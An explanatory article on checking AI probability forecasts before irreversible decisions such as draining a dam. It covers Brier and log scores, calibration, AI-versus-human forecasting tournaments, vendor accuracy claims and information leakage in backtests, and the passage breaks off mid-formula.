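# Verifying AI-generated forecasts before irreversible, high-stakes decisions

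## What it means to verify a forecast before acting on it

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 4% chance that a certain dam fails within ten years. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and governments, insurers and investors rely on them too. AI systems now produce them, and on questions that come due within months they do about as well as the best human forecasters. They are also fast and cheap, so institutions have begun to consult them. To verify a forecast is to find out whether it is reliable enough for the decision that would depend on it. Institutions can correct most everyday decisions after acting, but when a decision is irreversible they have to check the forecast first, often years before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

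### What a probability forecast claims

A forecast can be checked only if someone can eventually settle the question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys forecasting systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the survey, a question about an event has four parts: the event, a rule for deciding whether it happened, a date by which the answer is due, and the information available when the forecaster answers. The forecast is the probability of the event given that information, so it depends partly on what the forecaster knows. Two engineers who have read different inspection reports can give different probabilities of the same dam failing, even if neither has made a mistake.

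A forecast expressed in words can be too vague to verify. In Harvard Kennedy School's (2026) account of a forecasting panel, the psychologist Philip Tetlock points out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Tetlock's tournaments identified the "superforecasters", a small group of people with exceptional records of accuracy, who habitually give their forecasts as numbers.

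Even a numerical forecast is hard to prove wrong with one event. Suppose one forecaster gives a dam a 4% chance of failing within ten years and a rival gives it 1%. If the dam stands, an outcome to which they gave chances of 96% and 99%, the evidence barely favours the rival, by a ratio of 1.03 to 1. If the dam fails, the evidence favours the first forecaster by four to one, which is well short of proof and is available only after the failure. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Testing any other probability requires many forecasts, to check whether, for example, about 4% of the events given a 4% chance happened. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration.

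### Three things people call verification

In meteorology, verification means scoring past forecasts against what happened. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose guide to the methods is on the World Meteorological Organization's site, uses the word this way. A common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

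A good score is only one part of what makes a forecast good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes) from quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps people make decisions). Scoring measures quality. Higher quality does not guarantee higher value because the relation between them is nonlinear, and Murphy warned that a forecast that does better on too narrow a measure of quality may even be less useful to the person relying on it.

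Verification can also mean checking the grounds of a particular forecast. For example, an auditor can check whether the system found the latest inspection report, whether the report is genuine, and whether the forecast number follows from it. Unlike scoring, an auditor can do this before the outcome is known. However, the system's written argument may not be the real source of the number. Xu and colleagues note that an AI system can produce a coherent chain of steps and a conclusion that the steps do not support, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because no outcome is yet available to expose it.

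A forecasting method can have a strong record and sensible grounds and still be unsuited to the decision at hand. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker addresses this problem in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She starts from a 1994 paper by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, who objected to the word "verification" for computer models because nobody can establish a model's assumptions with certainty and impressive past performance does not guarantee more of it. Parker proposes asking whether a model is adequate for a purpose instead of whether it is true. A model is adequate in a single instance if someone uses it once and gets the right result. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way in similar circumstances would very likely succeed. An institution about to drain a reservoir needs the second kind of adequacy, which one correct forecast about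 one dam does not establish.

According to Parker, a model's adequacy depends jointly on what is being modelled, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, so praise for a model "in general" means little. For example, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some CMIP6 models, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables. However, Wallis argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026) that fitness for purpose can fail as a standard when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Wallis is discussing scientific data, not forecasts, but an institution that buys forecasts from a company seems to be in much the same position.

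### How AI forecasters arrive at a number

One kind of AI forecaster is a language model with access to a search engine. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. It passes the question to ten agents, which are separate runs of a language model. Each agent searches the news, choosing each search based on the results of the last, and ends with an argument and a probability. Single runs are unstable because one may miss a key article, another may start from the wrong base rate (how often such events have happened before), and some land far from the rest by chance. Averaging the ten probabilities removes much of this noise. A supervisor agent then compares the arguments, runs further searches on the points in dispute, and replaces the average with its own forecast if it reports high confidence in that forecast. Finally, a formula pushes the result away from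 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows what a customer of an AI forecasting company sees. Its author asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question. The author's ideal test would be to wait until 2040 and check whether the rate had halved.

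The other kind of AI forecaster learns from records of past weather. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes the one that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs. The model learned how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next by training on data from 1979 to 2023. To forecast, it computes the next state, then uses that output to compute the one after. Random noise makes each run different. ECMWF makes 51 runs, and the share in which an event occurs can serve as the event's probability. The model produces no written argument, so checking the grounds for its forecast means checking the input data and whether the output is physically plausible.

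Fitness needs a separate check, as the same system shows. Lang and Magnusson report that it beats the centre's physics-based ensemble by up to 25% on some measures. Yet when Storm Hans brought as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems forecast too little, and the AI system fell further short. Its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, is a likely reason. For someone worried about a flood above a dam, that storm is more relevant than the overall scores, although it is only one storm. A change in a system's inputs can also affect its accuracy. ECMWF found that the first version performed worse on trial data from an upgrade of the physics-based system that supplies its starting conditions, so it replaced that version on the day of the upgrade, 12 May 2026.

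### Decisions that nobody can undo

An irreversible decision is one that is impossible or ruinously expensive to undo. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree that depends on how difficult and expensive it would be to restore what was lost. People can restore a lost forest at great expense, but they cannot restore the dead. In a stricter sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work, which can never be recovered. Permanence justifies special care only when the loss is also large, so the permanent loss of a wisdom tooth would not qualify.

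Three kinds of decision show the range:

- **Relocating a town.** A government can rebuild the houses on the old site, but it will struggle to bring back the neighbours, shops and jobs that have scattered.
- **Starting a war.** A ceasefire can end the fighting within days and restores nobody who died in it.
- **Altering the climate on purpose**, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the spraying is easy to stop. But if greenhouse gases have kept building up in the meantime, stopping abruptly would let the suppressed warming return fast.

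Waiting can be as irreversible as acting, since the flood may come before the town has moved. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Money sunk into a policy cannot be recovered, which favours waiting for better information, but environmental damage can also be permanent, which favours acting early. Sunstein likewise describes irreversibilities on all sides. So an institution cannot ensure its safety by refusing to act on every forecast it has failed to verify, because refusing may also cause a permanent loss. The value of keeping its choice open (which economists call option value) depends partly on whether it will learn anything while it waits.

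### The dam and the 2% threshold

In an invented case, an AI forecaster gives a 4% chance that a dam above a town will fail within ten years. Permanently draining the reservoir would cause 1 unit of loss, in water, power and livelihoods, while a failure would cause 50 units. We assume that draining removes the danger completely and that the town must choose now.

If the probability of failure is *p*, leaving the reservoir full has an expected loss of 50 × *p* units. Draining it loses 1 unit whatever happens, so draining has the smaller expected loss when *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. This action threshold is the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. At 4%, the expected loss from a full reservoir is 2 units, twice the loss from draining it. At 1%, the expected loss is half a unit, so draining would lose more than it would be expected to save.

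The audit therefore has to distinguish a 4% chance from a 1% chance, though most people would call both "very unlikely". Reliably separating likely events from unlikely ones does not show that a forecaster can make this finer distinction. Scores are little help with such low probabilities. Stating 4% when the true chance is 1% adds an average of 0.03², or 0.0009, to the Brier score. Stating 53% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount, even though only the first error changes what happens to the reservoir.

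Small choices inside an AI forecaster can change the recommendation. The final formula in Alur and colleagues' system converts the probability to odds, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by about 1.73 (the square root of 3). If the dam forecast came from such a system, a published 4% would have started as 13.8%. Alur and colleagues took their multiplier from earlier work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. A multiplier of 2.27 would have given their system its best score, but it would have turned the same 13.8% into 1.5%, reversing the recommendation with no change in the evidence about the dam. The formula's largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, not from forecasts of rare events.

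A weather ensemble has a cruder version of the problem. If one of 51 runs shows a dangerous flood, the share is 1.96%, and if two do, it is 3.92%, so the decision would depend on a single run. Adding more runs is easy and would make the share more precise, but it would still be a share of the model's own simulations. Close agreement between systems can mislead as well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also reports that the two companies' systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development at 1% and 2.2%. Those forecasts look similar, but the same probabilities would lead to opposite decisions about the dam.

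### From question to decision

An auditor can follow the forecast along a chain with five links: question, evidence, model, probability, decision.

Verification starts with the question, because a careful answer to the wrong question is useless. For the dam, "fails" could mean a collapse, water over the top, or an emergency release that floods the lower streets. In the common cold example, one ambiguity in the wording moved the human superforecaster's estimate between 5% and 10%. That twofold difference is as large as the one between 4% and the dam's threshold.

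The evidence is whatever reached the system before it answered. A language model that searches the news may have read forty articles about the dam and none of the seepage measurements in the operator's files. The model is the procedure that turned the evidence into a judgment, including the version used, the number of runs and the instructions. This link is easier to inspect in some designs than in others. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model judges only how strongly each piece of evidence bears on the question, and an explicit calculation combines those judgments, so an auditor could trace how much each item contributed. For the next link, the probability, the auditor needs both the number before any correction and the number the institution received.

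The audit should also cover the decision, although the forecaster doesn't make it. Alur and colleagues caution that their results do not remove the need for human oversight when the stakes are high. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, wants prediction to lead up to the decision and a responsible human to take over from there. That person has to answer for the size of the possible losses as well as the probability. If a dam failure would cause a loss of 25 units instead of 50, the threshold rises to 4%, which equals the forecast, so the forecast no longer settles the decision.

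## What a track record shows

A forecaster's track record is its scores on questions it answered before anyone knew the outcome. For the dam, the town needs a record precise enough to show that events the system gives a 4% chance happen more than 2% of the time. The published records of AI forecasters are good, but not nearly precise enough to show this.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The reverse is possible too, and in 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score combines the two:

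Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, with stated probability *f*ₖ, and let *o*ₖ be the share of its events that happened. Let *o* be the share that happened across all groups. Then:

- calibration error = the sum of *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)², divided by *N*
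- discrimination = the sum of *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)², divided by *N*
- uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

The uncertainty term depends on the events alone, so no forecaster can change it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 dams, of which 40 will fail within ten years. Ana gives every dam a 4% chance of failing. Ben gives 31% to 100 dams in poor repair and 1% to the other 900. Of the 100, 31 fail, and of the 900, 9 fail. Carla sorts the dams into the same two groups as Ben but gives them 15% and 3%. The last column of the table shows the total loss if every owner drains the reservoir when the forecast is above 2%, counting 1 unit for each draining and 50 for each failure.

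| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 1,000 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0303 | 550 |
| Carla | 0.0029 | 0.0081 | 0.0332 | 1,000 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone who already knows the national failure rate. Carla's score is clearly better than Ana's, but both forecasters' estimates lead to the same decisions because 3% and 15% are both above the threshold. Since the overall score can improve without improving any decisions, an auditor needs to see calibration near 2% separately.

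The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The rules differ most on rare events. If a dam fails, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who said 0.01% gets a barely worse 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. This harsher penalty suits decisions about disasters, although a single bad miss can dominate a forecaster's record.

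### How AI forecasters have scored

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison between AI and human forecasters, because both answer the same questions in the same months. Its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, so luck on the shared 99 could not affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

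The table gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
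| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

Metaculus derives these scores from the logarithmic score. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly four-fifths of the probability that the professionals gave it. The p-value for summer, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

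That result is consistent with equality but does not prove it. In spring, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way on 99 questions. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a margin of one point either way would take about 1,300 questions. The best individual professionals also remained ahead in summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

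People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In September a bot won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Winning on fifty questions takes luck as well as skill, but other bots also ranked high. De Neufville, who was working with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August.

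Rankings also depend on who else is counted, so a company could truthfully advertise very different results for the same forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of one of Metaculus's own bots, which ranked 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, putting it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

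### The parity claim and its human baseline

Half the questions on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, where a market or crowd has already put a probability on the event. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the prediction-platform questions, which no system had done before.

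The benchmark scores forecasts on an index of 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Matching superforecasters is still far from certainty. Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not.

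Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, with little updating, although research has found that teams do better. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute had itself disclosed the main weakness. People and machines answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for difficulty used to compare them becomes less reliable with time. The human results on market questions also rest on only 57 questions that have settled.

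The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Until it does, FutureEval is the better evidence for parity, since its professionals and bots answer the same questions.

### Skill means beating a baseline

A forecaster may score well because the questions were easy or because they copied someone else's answers. Forecasters therefore measure skill against a baseline, a forecast that anyone could have made with little effort. One common measure of skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. With the national failure rate as the baseline, Ben's skill is 0.21 and Ana's is zero.

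ForecastBench's market questions have an unusually strong baseline, because the organisers show entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system could score respectably by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026, a pseudonym) compared 527 entries with the market price. It found that 442 did worse by more than chance would explain, and none did demonstrably better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entrants had been shown, but the calculation appears to use the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent and somewhat more accurate. Measured against the price shown, the results are less lopsided but still poor. An entrant who copied that price would have scored about 70.9 on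 the index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

With 527 entries, a few will seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus set a stricter standard of proof. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat the market on an ordinary test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers the ordinary test fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weaker for Cassi, since the institute had singled it out for ranking first on the same leaderboard.

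The benchmark's organisers also ran their own test models with and without the price. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the score of 50 for always answering 50%. It rose to 68.1 with the price, but the models would have scored higher by copying the price.

An institution that wants an accurate answer need not mind a system copying market prices if there is a market on its question. But there is no market on this dam, and a record earned by copying prices is little evidence of how well the system would forecast without them. The town should ask for the system's scores on questions with no market price, compared with a baseline such as the failure rate of dams of the same type and age.

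A comparison with a baseline also needs enough questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The company published these figures while Alaska was too close to call, counting it as a win for Mary Peltola. A Peltola loss would have raised the company's score to 0.108, a change larger than its reported lead over Polymarket, although that lead would have grown.

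### A vendor's 25,000 correct predictions

Sellers of forecasts often report a simpler measure than a Brier score. Rhombus Power sells the US government a prediction system called Ambient. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* reports that Rhombus Power's chief executive, Anshuman Roy, claimed about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions Ambient made in 2023 were accurate, or about 78%.

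Whether 78% is impressive depends on what Ambient was predicting. If the questions were like "Will there be an attack here this week?" and attacks followed 5% of the time, always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time. If Ambient had to name the day of each attack within a month, 78% would be extraordinary. The published claim gives no base rates, so readers cannot tell these cases apart.

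Counting correct answers also discards information needed for the dam decision. Among the 1,000 dams, Ana and Ben never give a probability above 50%, so if every forecast below 50% counts as a "no", they are both right 96% of the time. Ben's forecasts would still save the country 450 units. A buyer should ask Rhombus for the stated probabilities, the outcomes and the rule for calling a prediction accurate. The buyer should also ask how many of the 32,000 predictions were nearly the same, because a hundred daily predictions about the same quiet border provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

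### How many forecasts a rare event needs

Suppose the AI forecaster had given the dam a 1% chance of failure, and the town wanted evidence that dams with that rating fail less than 2% of the time. The town could look at other dams with the same rating. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* independent dams is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate of 2% with 95% confidence, the town would therefore need about 150 dams, each followed for ten years, with no failures.

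Even a perfectly calibrated system would usually fail that test. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that all 150 dams survive is 22%. If one dam fails, the number of dams needed rises to 236.

Telling a 4% rate from a 1% rate takes a similar number. Suppose an auditor follows 137 dams that the system rated at 4%, and accepts the rating if at least four fail. If the true rate is 1%, the auditor will wrongly accept the rating about 5% of the time. If the true rate is 4%, the auditor will wrongly reject it about 20% of the time. Keeping both errors below 5% takes 261 dams and a cutoff of six failures. Telling 4% from the 2% threshold takes more than 400 dams, even with error rates of 5% and 20%.

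Those looser rates are conventional in statistics, but they suit the town badly because they allow the worse mistake four times as often as the other. Leaving the reservoir full when the true chance is 4% is twice as bad as draining it when the chance is 1%. With the same 137 dams and a cutoff of three failures, the auditor would conclude 4% about 16% of the time when the truth is 1%, and 1% about 9% of the time when the truth is 4%, which is closer to what the town needs.

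All these numbers depend on the dams failing independently. One storm can destroy several dams in the same valley, so 150 dams on one river provide far less evidence than 150 spread across a continent.

Current tournaments are too small for this kind of test. If ten of the 99 shared questions in FutureEval's spring round had concerned events with a true 4% chance, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of the ten happened. ForecastBench has more questions. AI entrants there have answered as many as 3,076 market questions that have since settled, and Dominus found that about half of such questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A vendor with a record there could publish its calibration on low-probability events alone, which would be more useful to the town than its leaderboard rank.

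### From a few months to ten years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that settled within months. The spring FutureEval questions had all settled by the end of May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but the questions settled so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April. A ten-year question from ForecastBench's 2024 human round will not settle until 2034.

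Some of the skill shown in three-month forecasts probably carries over to ten-year ones, because finding the right base rate and reading an inspection report correctly help at any range. But over three months conditions usually stay the same, and a forecaster can score well by knowing them in detail. Over ten years the dam ages, its owner may cut maintenance, and rainfall may change, so a small error about any of these trends has time to grow.

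Nobody has yet measured how quickly forecasting skill declines on less familiar kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats this decline as the field's next problem and includes AI progress as an example. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise proves little, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so their errors do not cancel out.

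Forecasts can be well calibrated on average and still have such a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Good calibration on elections and share prices is therefore weak evidence that forecasts about dams will be well calibrated.

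Splitting the ten years into one-year forecasts does not reduce the total exposure needed to test them. If the risk is constant, a 2% chance over ten years is about 0.2% a year. Ruling that out would take about 1,500 dams that all survive one year, which is the same exposure as 150 dams over ten years. An agency with 1,500 comparable dams could finish the test in a year, but it would have to assume that the tenth year is no more dangerous than the first. The town is consulting a forecaster partly to find out whether that is true.

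Waiting for 150 ten-year forecasts to settle would also produce a track record for an obsolete system, because the vendor would almost certainly be selling a different one by then. The bot team's score rose from −20.03 to −1.25 in about a year as developers entered new bots and newer models.

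## Testing an AI forecaster on past events

A backtest avoids the wait by asking today's system about the past. The town could take a thousand dams, ask the system to forecast, as if it were 2016, which would fail within ten years, and score the answers the same afternoon. The town could repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers also rely on backtests to compare new models quickly.

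The test is fair only if the system answers with what people could have known in 2016. Researchers call it leakage when knowledge of the outcome, or of later events, reaches the system during the test. Leakage usually gives the system a better score than it would get when forecasting events that haven't happened yet.

### Questions that give away the answer

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. Similarly, if a backtest run in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

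Published tests contain this flaw. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had settled early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when the test took place. Testers can avoid this flaw by using only questions for which they could by now have confirmed any possible answer. A ten-year forecast of whether a dam will fail that starts in 2020 can have settled by 2026 only if the dam failed, so the town's test has to use forecasts that start in 2016 or earlier.

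The wording of questions written from old news reports can reveal the answer. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no access to news. It still got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. The same method got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus.

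The town could easily make the same mistake, since dams mostly make the news when they fail. It should also draw its thousand dams from a 2016 register, because a current one may omit dams that have since collapsed.

### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this restriction on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They used a language model to grade about 39,000 pages that Google returned under its date filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

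The pages revealed the later information in several ways. The owners of a missile-test database first published in 2017 had kept adding launches. An article from 2016 had a box of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had been none.

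El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With strongly leaking pages, the score improved to 0.108. They chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so this is close to the worst case. But leaks are more common with older cutoffs, and the town's test would go back to 2016. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

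Even when every page predates an event, search results can leak information about it, because today's search engine ranks the pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search about a dam that later collapsed might likewise put an obscure inspection report first.

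Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leakage in the reasons that models give for their predictions. They broke each written argument into separate claims, dated every claim, and weighted it by how far it moved the prediction. On questions that settled after the models' training ended, leaked claims carried 17–18.5% of the weight when the models used date-filtered search and less than 1% when they did not search. Adding a supervising program that removed claims postdating the forecast cut the share to about 3–4%. Checking written arguments can miss leakage that affects the prediction without appearing in the argument.

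A safer approach is to replace the live web with a frozen archive. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles, releases them by date, and blocks all other access to the web. But its archive starts in 2023, and a news archive is unlikely to hold a dam's seepage measurements. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) kept live search but added a second filter that reads each result before the forecaster does. Of the results that passed, 1.37% still leaked. The system can read up to 20 results per forecast, so if the leaks were spread at random, about a quarter of forecasts that read all 20 would include at least one.

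The filter that selects pages for the forecaster must not have access to the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises an earlier system whose filter received each question with its outcome, because the choice of pages could then depend on the event the system was supposed to forecast.

### What the model already knows

A language model without web access still retains what it learned in training. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge supposedly ends, but they intend it as guidance for users. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October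 had discussed a November visit.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its training cutoff, because its developer cannot have trained it on events after its release. But developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster, which leaves little time for questions about later events to resolve. By December 2026, a model with a cutoff of January 2026 can be tested on only about eleven months of events that it was not trained on. Its training data covers almost all of any ten-year period that has already ended, so the town cannot use such a period to test its ten-year forecasts fairly.

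Telling a model to ignore what it knows about past events only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between their scores on events they had probably read about and events too recent for them to have read about. Differences in question difficulty are unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past the events, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped before them, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither had seen.

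Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leakage. Models trained to reason at length showed more leakage than the others, yet nearly 99% of their arguments did not mention later events. Training can reduce leakage more than instructions do. The method in *TEMPO* (2026), which rewards a model for respecting the cutoff date, reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three kinds of task.

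A model may also have read other people's forecasts. In May 2023, for example, users of the prediction platform Manifold began betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets. A model that has read these forecasts can copy them, so Paleka and colleagues recommend using the crowd's forecast as the baseline. For dams, the baseline would be engineers' published safety ratings.

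Even a backtest with no leakage covers only one stretch of history. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a system that treated one result as certain had roughly an even chance of an outstanding score. Similarly, a system that assumed dry weather would do very well on questions about dams if the test covered a dry decade. Testing over several separate periods makes it less likely that a system will score well by luck.

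### Why the usual check fails

Testers commonly look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. If the model scores much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can indicate leakage where there is none.

Researchers tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions by date into an older and a newer half, and measured how much the model improved on the crowd's Brier score in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check for leaked outcomes would have wrongly flagged all four.

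This happens because a model's information about the world is most complete just before its cutoff and then goes out of date, though using that information is legitimate. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

They also prove that scores alone can never separate leakage from legitimate recent knowledge. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions that settled before its cutoff, and let *B* be the amount by which leakage lowered that score. The honest score would have been *m* + *B*, but the tester sees only *m*. If leakage helps on average and stops at the cutoff, the scores establish only that

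0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*

The worst possible Brier score is 1, so if the model scored 0.10, leakage could have improved its score by anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding more questions does not narrow this range. An auditor could reasonably assume that, without leakage, the model would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Leakage could then account for at most 0.15, but the model could still be anything from very good to useless. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either, because the model might have done worse on the older questions without it.

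### How little leakage it takes

A model may have absorbed only a hint of the outcome. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull from the honest forecast towards what happened:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

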